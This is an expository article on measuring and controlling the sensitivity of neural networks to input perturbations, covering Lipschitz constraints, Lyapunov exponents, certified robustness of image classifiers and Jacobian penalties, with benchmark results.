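# Controlling the sensitivity of neural networks to input perturbations through training

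## What sensitivity to input perturbations means and how it is measured

The sensitivity of a neural network to input perturbations is how much its output or internal state changes when its input changes slightly. The perturbation might be sensor noise, a few altered pixels or a rounding error. As it passes through the network, it can die out, persist or grow. Strong growth lets an attacker fool an image classifier with changes too small for a person to notice, and it makes a long simulation drift away from the system it imitates. Too little sensitivity is also a problem. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, point out that a network whose response is close to zero for every input is useless.

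Training can control sensitivity with four aims. It can cap sensitivity, so that no perturbation of any input grows by more than a stated factor. It can lower sensitivity by penalizing strong responses at the training examples, which gives no guarantee at other inputs. It can set sensitivity to a chosen value, for instance by requiring nearby states to separate at a given rate. And it can maximise sensitivity, driving nearby states apart as fast as the network allows. A method that achieves one aim need not achieve another. For example, a network that ignores its input satisfies every cap, and an objective that rewards separation keeps rewarding it beyond the intended rate. The hardest question is whether training can achieve a chosen rate, and stating it requires some definitions.

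### Networks and training

A neural network is a function made of layers. In a plain feed-forward network, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function such as tanh. The result is the input of the next layer. A recurrent network applies the same layer at every time step and carries its state from each step to the next.

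Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, or training objective, which the designer chooses so that it is large when the outputs are far from the desired ones. At each step, gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, multiplies it by a factor called the learning rate, and subtracts the product from the weight. A training run repeats this step many times. The designer can add other terms to the loss, including a measure of sensitivity, and gradient descent will also work on them if a computer can differentiate them with a reasonable amount of computation.

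### The Jacobian, the Lipschitz constant and the Lyapunov exponent

Let f be a network and x an input. For a very small perturbation δ, the change in the output is nearly linear in δ:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ J(x) δ

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. It maps a small ball of perturbations to an ellipsoid, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the ball along the ellipsoid's axes. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. The largest, σ₁, is called the spectral norm and is the growth factor in the worst direction.

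By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with n layers is the product Jₙ ⋯ J₂J₁, with one factor per layer. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) writes each factor as DW, where W is the layer's weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the activation function, such as tanh, at the current state. Training can therefore change sensitivity by changing the weights or by moving the states to steeper or flatter parts of the activation function.

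The Jacobian concerns one input. The Lipschitz constant covers all of them. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, L equals the largest value that σ₁(J(x)) reaches or approaches over all x, a link that *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) bases on a theorem of Rademacher. When L is below 1, the function brings every pair of inputs closer together, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, gives it the usual name of contraction map.

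The Lyapunov exponent describes repetition. Suppose that a map f sends each state xₜ to the next one, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). The sequence of states is a trajectory. After n steps a tiny perturbation δ₀ of the starting state has become δₙ = Jₙ ⋯ J₁ δ₀, and the exponent is its average logarithmic growth per step over an endless run:

λ = lim (n → ∞) (1/n) ln(‖δₙ‖ / ‖δ₀‖)

The perturbation then grows roughly as e^(λn). Nearby trajectories separate exponentially when λ is positive and merge when it is negative. A system with d state variables has d exponents, one for each singular value of the product of Jacobians. The largest governs almost every perturbation, and "divergence rate" is a plain name for it. Chaos is motion that stays bounded while its divergence rate is positive; a rate of exactly zero marks criticality, the border between decay and growth. Stopping after n steps gives the finite-time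 Lyapunov exponent:

λₙ(x₀) = (1/n) ln σ₁(Jₙ ⋯ J₁)

For example, a map of the plane that multiplies the first coordinate by 1.2 and the second by 0.5 at every step has singular values 1.2 and 0.5 everywhere. After ten steps, a perturbation of 0.001 along the first axis grows to 0.001 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0062, and one of the same size along the second axis shrinks to 0.001 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.000001. The two Lyapunov exponents are ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the Lipschitz constant is 1.2 for one step and about 6.2 for ten.

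A perturbation that points halfway between the axes grows to about 0.0044 in ten steps, an apparent rate of 0.15 per step. After a hundred steps the apparent rate is 0.179, because growth along the expanding axis dominates. Almost any perturbation therefore gives the largest exponent if the run is long enough, but a short run can misstate it. The map has a positive exponent but is not chaotic, because its states grow without bound. Chaos also requires something that folds the motion back, as tanh does by flattening out for large values.

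### Where the measures disagree

In the two-axis map, a perturbation in the worst direction grows by 20% in one step, but the squared growth factor averaged over random directions is (1.2² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.845, so a typical perturbation shrinks at first. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) computed both quantities for the feed-forward blocks of a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The spectral norm, σ₁, exceeded 1 in every layer, while the average factor was below 1 in the first few layers and above 1 in the rest. A defence against attackers has to account for σ₁ because an attacker can choose the direction, whereas the average is more realistic for random sensor noise.

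The choice of inputs matters even more. A Lipschitz constant depends on the worst possible input, even if no user would ever supply it. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for networks in general. Researchers instead use the largest σ₁(J(x)) over the training examples as a lower bound and the product of the layers' spectral norms as an upper bound. Khromov and Singh checked both on a small classifier with two inputs, where a million sample points could cover the whole input region. The lower bound was 135.8, the dense sample gave an estimate of 144.2, and the upper bound was 389.1. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

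They consider the lower bound more faithful than the upper bound. To test this, they blended the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms into new, harder inputs. In a smaller ResNet, the norms rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about inputs that resemble the data, but a guarantee requires an upper bound.

Trained classifiers can also be much more sensitive at some inputs than at others. Storm and colleagues computed the largest finite-time exponent at many inputs of fully connected tanh networks. On a problem with two classes of points in the plane, large positive exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the classes, where the classifier has to change its answer. These ridges faded as the layers grew wider. On handwritten digits, a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units had small or negative exponents at the centre of each digit's cluster and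 larger ones between clusters, and it misclassified test digits with large exponents more often. Averaging the exponent over all inputs would hide these differences, and a penalty that pushed every exponent down equally would interfere most at the class boundary, where the network needs to be sensitive.

Perturbations can shrink over several steps even when every step stretches some direction. Suppose the two-axis map alternates with its mirror image, which multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 1.2. Each step has a spectral norm of 1.2, so the product of the norms over ten steps is about 6.2. But each pair of steps multiplies both coordinates by 0.6, so ten steps shrink every perturbation to about 8% of its size. This misalignment between the directions that successive steps stretch is one reason why layer-by-layer upper bounds are so loose.

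It also occurs in trained language models. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured it in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The logarithm of the largest growth factor through the full stack was 67% of the sum of the layers' separate logarithms at the start of training and 36% at the end. The individual layers became far more expansive, but the directions that successive layers stretched lined up less well, so the exponent of the whole stack rose only from 0.87 to about 1.1 per layer. These figures come from eight prompts of 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and nobody has yet shown that the pattern holds in large models.

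Dividing total growth by the number of steps can mislead too. In *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, Kent (2022) searched for the small image changes that moved a network's output most. In one example, the change grew about 747-fold through the 18 layers of ResNet18, and solving 747 ≈ e^(18λ) gives λ ≈ 0.368 per layer. Averaged over many images and perturbation sizes, the growth factor was 781 for ResNet18 and 847 for ResNet152, which has 152 layers. These totals are similar, but the rates are 0.37 and 0.044 per layer. The total matters for a classifier, while the rate matters for a system that runs indefinitely. Kent measures length as a root mean square over entries, so these factors are not singular values, and describes exponential growth as a shorthand with obvious limits.

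### Trajectories over layers, time steps and generated text

The Lyapunov exponent is defined as a limit over infinitely many iterations of a map. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100 in the language models that Farid considers, and each layer has its own weights, so only finite-time exponents exist for it. These vary with the input and with the range of layers used to compute them. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, therefore define the exponent as a function of a starting point and a time interval. They use networks in which continuous time replaces the layer index, and train these networks to suppress large exponents only in the early part of the interval.

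Recurrent networks, learned simulators and controllers in a feedback loop apply the same map at every time step and can run indefinitely, so the infinite-time limit makes sense for them. A computer has to estimate this limit from a long finite run, using an algorithm that rescales the perturbations along the way.

Jaca and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trajectory in a language model. The vertical trajectory follows one token's state through the layers, and the horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's state from one generated token to the next. They added tiny random noise to the numerical representation of a prompt and had the model continue it, always choosing the most probable token. In roughly 90% of pairs, the two texts began identically, and the distance between the internal states could even shrink. Once one token differed, it became part of the context for everything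 after it, and the trajectories jumped apart. Exponential curves fit such a jump badly, so they also count the tokens until the first difference, and they concede that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the largest exponent. Their evidence for chaos in generated text is suggestive, but it comes from a single small model.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoids discrete token choices by feeding the model the average of all tokens' numerical representations, weighted by the probabilities it has just assigned to them. The prompt and input length stay fixed. This gives a smooth map of a bounded region into itself, and a theorem of Oseledets guarantees that its Lyapunov exponents exist in the strict sense, though Jones still has to estimate them from finite runs. In one model with half a billion parameters, 30% of the settings in a fine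 grid counted as chaotic. In a random sample of these, 74% remained chaotic for 100,000 steps, so a positive finite-time exponent does not guarantee lasting chaos. These results do not carry over to ordinary text generation, where the context grows.

### Sensitivity of the training run

Gradient descent is also an iterated map, with the weights as its state, so two training runs that start from almost the same weights may end far apart. We cannot infer from this how the trained network responds to a changed input.

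Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) draw the same distinction in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* before measuring how training runs diverge. They trained copies of a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on handwritten digits, with each starting weight differing by at most 0.00000001 between copies. At a learning rate of 10, far above the usual range, the distance between runs grew exponentially for about 30 passes through the data, with an average exponent of 0.68 per pass. At small learning rates the exponent was not positive.

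Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used more conventional settings and kept all randomness the same between paired training runs of an image network. Changing a single weight at the start sent the two runs to different solutions, meaning that the loss rose along the straight line between their final weights. The same perturbation had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. However, the distance between the weights did not grow exponentially, so sensitivity to the starting weights does not prove that the Lyapunov exponent is positive. The learning rate is a likely reason for the difference between the two results, though the networks and optimisation procedures also differed.

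## Limiting worst-case sensitivity with Lipschitz constraints

Ordinary training does not limit a network's Lipschitz constant and tends to increase it. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, converts the network's scores for each class into probabilities and is large when the correct class gets a low probability. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number greater than 1 lowers the loss further without changing its predictions. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that the Lipschitz constant grows without limit as this loss approaches zero. When they trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold in 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out digits stayed at about 99%.

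A Lipschitz constraint prevents this growth by restricting the weights or the architecture. It also makes the upper bound usable, whereas the bound for an ordinary deep network is far too loose to give a useful guarantee.

### Bounding each layer

The method rests on one inequality. If the first layer stretches no perturbation by more than L₁, and the second stretches none by more than L₂, the two together stretch none by more than L₁L₂. For a network f made of K layers,

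Lip(f) ≤ Lip(f₁) × Lip(f₂) × … × Lip(f_K)

where Lip is the Lipschitz constant. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds an offset has the spectral norm of W as its constant, because the offset cancels when we subtract one output from another. Common activation functions have a constant of 1. These include tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The designer therefore only has to limit the largest singular value of each weight matrix. If none exceeds 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches no perturbation at all. This choice of limit costs little generality. As Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, point out, multiplying a 1-Lipschitz function by L gives any L-Lipschitz function one might want. (Standard attention layers, the core of language models, have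 no finite constant and need a different treatment.)

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced a simple way of imposing the limit. They wanted to stabilise the training of a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Whenever the network uses a weight matrix W, spectral normalisation divides it by its largest singular value, σ₁(W), so that the largest singular value becomes 1. Computing σ₁ exactly at every training step would be slow, so they estimate it by power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of W times the vector approaches σ₁. Since the weights change little between training steps, one round per step is enough if it starts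 from the previous vector.

The product bound can be loose even for two small layers. If the first multiplies by diag(2, 0.5) and the second by diag(0.5, 2), each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so the true constant is 1. Spectral normalisation would divide both matrices by 2, giving diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). The bound is then 1, and the true constant is 0.25. Ten such pairs in a row would still have a bound of 1, but their true constant would be about 0.000001, so the network would hardly respond to its input.

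Better analysis can narrow the gap after training. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) treats a recurrent network that runs for N steps as a feed-forward network with N layers. It then searches for the smallest L that can be proved from the limits on the activation function's slope, considering all the steps together. For networks that predict the levels in a system of tanks, the bound was about 1% above the largest growth found by searching on short sequences, and about 30% above it on longer ones. Such calculations require a lot of computation for large networks. Most certified image classifiers instead use layers for which the product bound, which is easy to compute, is already tight.

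### Orthogonal layers and activations that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a perturbation without changing its length, because all its singular values equal 1. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a stack of them has a true Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the bound obtained by multiplying their individual constants.

The activation function can still make a network less sensitive than the constraint allows. Backpropagation computes the gradient of an output with respect to the input by multiplying backwards through the layers' weights and activation slopes. ReLU has slope 0 wherever its input is negative, so each inactive unit removes one component of the gradient. If no layer may lengthen a vector, the other layers cannot restore the gradient's lost length. ReLU preserves that length only when every unit that matters is active,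 and the network is then linear.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove a limit on networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activation function acts on each unit separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. It therefore cannot represent even the absolute value |x|. The usual construction, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has weights 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second, so both layers have a spectral norm of √2. Normalising them gives |x|/2, which has half the slope that the constraint allows. In their experiments, tightening the constraint made ReLU units stay active most of the time, and the networks lost much of their ability to compute nonlinear functions.

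Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation that splits a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. With groups of two, GroupSort outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it outputs |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give exactly |x|, with no layer above the limit. Anil and colleagues prove that constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, caution that the proof limits a vector's largest entry and does not carry over directly to Euclidean length, which most certificates use.

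ReLU networks can avoid this weakness by using residual layers, which add their input back to their output. A layer of the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b) is 1-Lipschitz as long as τ is at most 2/σ₁(W)². With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, it computes −|x| exactly. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that networks of these layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region.

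Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so training needs another way to enforce this. One option is to add the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where I is the identity matrix. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so that 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Only a few such steps are practical per update, so the weights end up close to orthogonal but the strict guarantee is lost. Alternatively, the network can store an unrestricted matrix θ and compute its weights from a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the result is a rotation whose angle depends on θ. This method adds computation because the formula has to run on every pass during training.

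Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid that overhead by changing the optimiser. Their optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then multiplies W by a small rotation. Because each update is small, a few terms of the matrix exponential series approximate the rotation accurately enough, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. Image networks also need to combine neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions, which slide a small block of weights over the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves length only if the block has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so the convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes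 channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

### From a bound to a certified radius

A known Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee for each individual prediction. Let F be the vector of scores, L its Lipschitz constant, y the predicted class and j any other class. Consider the difference

F_y(x) − F_j(x)

It equals the product of F(x) with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2. A perturbation δ moves F(x) by at most L‖δ‖, so it changes the difference by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The prediction cannot change until the difference reaches zero for some class j, and the runner-up class has the smallest difference, called the margin. The certified radius is therefore

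r(x) = margin / (√2 L)

If the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.2 and the Lipschitz constant L is 1, the margin is 0.8 and no perturbation shorter than about 0.57 can change the predicted class. This calculation needs one run of the network.

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same photograph. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero after a perturbation of length 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only about 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24. Because the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network grows with its margin, training has to encourage large margins explicitly. A common method subtracts an offset of √2 Lε from the correct class's score inside the loss, so that the loss is low only on examples with a certified radius above ε.

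Randomised smoothing instead bounds sensitivity by adding noise. It runs any classifier on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. After a fixed transformation, the vote shares have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, whatever the classifier's weights are. But the guarantee is only probabilistic and, according to Hu and colleagues, requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image.

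A certificate can also be wrong because of how it is computed, even when the theorem behind it is correct. Power iteration approaches σ₁ from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Rounding can invalidate certificates too, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates even from a formally verified program that computes exactly, because the network itself used rounded arithmetic. An adversary who controls the weights can cause such failures on ordinary test images. Murray's correction bounds the rounding error over the whole region of allowed perturbations and adds it to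 the Lipschitz bound. Published accuracies generally do not include this correction.

### The best certified accuracies and their cost

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The usual values of ε are small: 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, measured as Euclidean length with pixel values between 0 and 1. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each value by about 0.65 of a brightness step on the 0 to 255 scale.

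*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents BRONet, which builds its orthogonal layers from reflections and had the best overall results of 2025. LipNeXt surpassed it in 2026. The table gives results as percentages, and clean accuracy means accuracy on unmodified images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, Tiny-ImageNet has 200 and ImageNet has 1,000.

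| Benchmark | Network | Extra generated training images | Clean | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
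| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The ImageNet version of LipNeXt has about two billion weights. Hu and colleagues also trained a version for the much larger radius of ε = 1, where it certified 22.4% of the images with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2%. An ordinary ResNet50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, so the loss of clean accuracy is still large on this benchmark.

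LipNeXt's 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is what a plain network reaches without a constraint, but LipNeXt needed 512 million weights and generated images to match it. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by training similar 18-layer networks on the same images, without generated data, and changing only the limit L on the Lipschitz constant.

| Limit L | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 (%) |
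|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 |
| none | 93.0 | no certificate |

The network with the best certified accuracy in this table lost nearly 15 points of clean accuracy, but it resisted actual attacks better than the unconstrained network. When Chiron and colleagues searched for harmful perturbations of length 0.5, the unconstrained network classified 0.3% of the images correctly and the network with L = 4 classified 51.8%. Adversarial training, which trains on the perturbed images that an attack produces, did better on both measures, with 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% under attack, but it does not prove that a stronger attack would fail.

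A certificate also covers only one type of perturbation. An attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 can produce a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, far above the radii in the table. A version of BRONet trained without generated images classified 21.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under that attack. Methods designed for this attack can certify about 35% of images, but their clean accuracy is around 50%.

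### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

A classifier needs some sensitivity to its input. If it has to output −1 at one input and +1 at another that is 0.5 away, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 2/0.5 = 4, so it cannot satisfy a limit of 1. Reasoning of this kind led some researchers to argue that Lipschitz constraints restrict what a classifier can learn.

Béthune and colleagues reply that only the sign of the output decides the class. The outputs −0.25 and +0.25 give the same two predictions and need a constant of only 1. Dividing any network's output by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions and the same resistance to attack. They prove that if a positive distance separates two classes, some 1-Lipschitz network classifies them without error. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary between the classes, which is positive on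 one side, negative on the other, and never changes by more than the input does. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so the constraint did not stop it from fitting an arbitrary boundary.

Finding such a network requires a rescaled loss. With an output of 0.25 on the correct side, cross-entropy assigns the correct class a probability of 56% and gives a loss of 0.58, only slightly below the 0.69 for an output of zero. Getting such close pairs right therefore reduces the loss less than widening the margin on easy examples does. If the loss multiplies the output by 20 first, the probability is 99.3% and the loss is 0.007. Béthune and colleagues call this multiplier the temperature. With a suitable value, a 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million weights reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attribute part of the poor reputation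 of these networks to the habit of leaving the multiplier at 1.

Chiron and colleagues note that multiplying the scores inside the loss has the same effect as raising L. This explains their results. A margin of 3 corresponds to a radius of 2.1 when L is 1 and 0.017 when L is 128. At the higher L, the loss is already small for images very close to the decision boundary, so training does little to move the boundary away from them. Rescaling the scores after training would leave the radius unchanged because it multiplies the margin and L by the same number.

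This reply settles what a constrained network can represent, but the most accurate classifier may still not be the most robust. Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases and its opposite in the rest. The second is always 0.1 times the label. A classifier that uses the second number is always right on unperturbed inputs, but a perturbation of 0.2 can reverse every answer. A classifier that uses the first number is right 95% of the time, with or without that perturbation. No classifier can match the accuracy of the one and the robustness of the other, because some inputs of opposite classes are only 0.2 apart. If perturbations are always smaller than 0.1, the second number is the better choice because a classifier that uses it is right even on perturbed inputs.

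The conflict therefore depends on the size of the perturbation relative to the distance between classes. Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST do not overlap. If they are also far enough apart, a perfect classifier with a radius of 36/255 exists, and the observed losses come from networks failing to learn it. The effect of extra data supports this explanation. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set of a LipNeXt network with 256 million weights, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on the same benchmark.

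Network size also affects certified robustness. BRONet's developers concluded from their experiments that Lipschitz networks cannot learn large margins because their capacity is limited. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, larger networks eventually became more accurate but less certifiably robust. Designers still have to trade accuracy for robustness with a given network and dataset, but the current size of that tradeoff does not seem to be an inevitable result of the Lipschitz constraint or the images.

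Chiron and colleagues propose a way of choosing L without trying many values. After each pass through the training data, they lower L if the network's probabilities on held-out images are too confident and raise it if they are too cautious. On CIFAR-10, L converged to about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting network had 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy, so the rule gives well-calibrated probabilities but does not maximise robustness. The final value of L also depends on the data, and was about 5 with 1,000 training images instead of 50,000.

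### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also be excessively invariant, meaning that its answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that should alter it. A classifier that always gives the same answer is the extreme case, with an infinite radius at every input. In the example of two inputs 0.5 apart with opposite labels, if a radius of 0.6 is valid at one of them, the classifier gives both the same answer and is wrong about one. A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a larger radius is better only while all the inputs within it have the same true class.

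Training for large margins can produce this error. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on two classes, each with a large cluster of points and a small one holding 10% of the class. At a low temperature, the network ignored the small clusters as noise. They also studied an objective that only maximises the average output on the correct side, counting errors as negative. A correctly classified example far from the decision boundary can then offset a misclassified one near it. They prove that the best function for this objective can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the two classes never overlap.

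The network with L = 1 in the comparison by Chiron and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Its certified accuracy is only 7 percentage points below its clean accuracy, but it misclassifies 37% of the unmodified images. It was also underconfident by 23 percentage points on average. Certified accuracy guards against part of this problem because it counts only correct predictions. However, it doesn't measure whether the certified region around a test image includes an altered image that a person would put in another class. Such cases are unlikely at a radius of 36/255 but become more of a concern as the radius grows.

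### How much of the limit a network uses

A Lipschitz constraint sets an upper limit on a network's sensitivity, but the actual sensitivity depends on the rest of training. With L = 128, the network of Chiron and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 0.8% at a perturbation length of 0.14, yet 32.8% of its answers were still correct under their attacks at a length of 0.5. Stronger attacks might lower the second figure, but the gap suggests that the network is much less sensitive around typical images than the constraint allows.

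The Lipschitz constant also gives only an upper bound on how fast trajectories diverge. If a map with Lipschitz constant L acts repeatedly, its largest Lyapunov exponent is at most ln L, and it can be any amount lower. For example, alternating diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) gives a bound of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, but the true rate is zero. Spectral normalisation lowers the bound to zero and the true rate to −0.69. A bound below zero guarantees that trajectories converge, which controllers make use of, but no upper bound can guarantee that they separate.

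In the special case of orthogonal layers of equal width with length-preserving activations, a tiny perturbation neither grows nor shrinks, so its growth rate per layer is exactly zero at almost every input. Multiplying each layer by a constant c would change the rate to ln c. The designer has to choose this rate before training, and it is the same in every direction and at almost every input. A network of this form therefore cannot copy a system whose rates differ between directions.

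## Penalties on sensitivity at the training data

A Lipschitz constraint limits a network's sensitivity at every possible input, and it usually lowers a classifier's accuracy. A sensitivity penalty is milder. It leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a term to the loss that grows with the network's sensitivity at the training examples. The trained network can still be highly sensitive wherever this reduces the rest of the loss by enough.

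### The objective and its cost

The usual objective is

task loss + (β/2) × average over the training examples of ‖J(x)‖²

where J(x) is the Jacobian from the input to the class scores and β is a weight that the designer chooses. In this formula ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squares of all the entries. It also equals σ₁² + σ₂² + …, so the penalty acts on all directions together and not only on the worst one. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, point out that for a linear model J is simply the weight matrix, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In a deep network the two differ because J also depends on the slopes of the activation functions at each input.

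Gradient descent needs the derivative of this penalty with respect to every weight, and the penalty itself contains derivatives with respect to the input. For the network f(x) = w₂ tanh(w₁x), the Jacobian is w₁w₂(1 − tanh²(w₁x)), and training has to differentiate the square of that expression with respect to w₁ and w₂. Software does this by double backpropagation. It runs backpropagation once to get the input gradient, recording each operation, and then backpropagates through those recorded operations.

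One backward pass computes the gradient of a single number, which gives one row of J. A classifier with C classes therefore needs C passes for the whole matrix, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Random projection estimates ‖J‖² in one pass. The program draws a random unit vector v with one entry per class and computes the gradient of the weighted sum of scores v · f(x), which is vᵀJ. Averaged over all directions, vvᵀ equals the identity matrix divided by C, so the average of C‖vᵀJ‖² is exactly ‖J‖². For the two-axis map with growth factors 1.2 and 0.5, ‖vᵀJ‖² lies between 0.25 and 1.44 depending on v, with an average of 0.845. Multiplying this average by C = 2 gives 1.69 = 1.2² + 0.5².

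An estimate from a single random projection can be far off, but the errors largely cancel across a batch of examples. With batches of 100 digits, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference between one random projection and the exact calculation, in either accuracy or the final size of the Jacobian. Training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as much computation as training without it for a small digit classifier, and about twice as much for an 18-layer image network. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already reported, in a test with 2,000 training digits, that projection loses no accuracy.

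On the full MNIST training set, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty reduced the norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1. Test accuracy was 99.0% with the penalty and 98.9% without it. Weight decay alone reduced the norm to 4.6, so much of the reduction is possible without double backpropagation. With only ten training digits per class, the penalty raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.5%, and combining it with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training) gave 86.3%.

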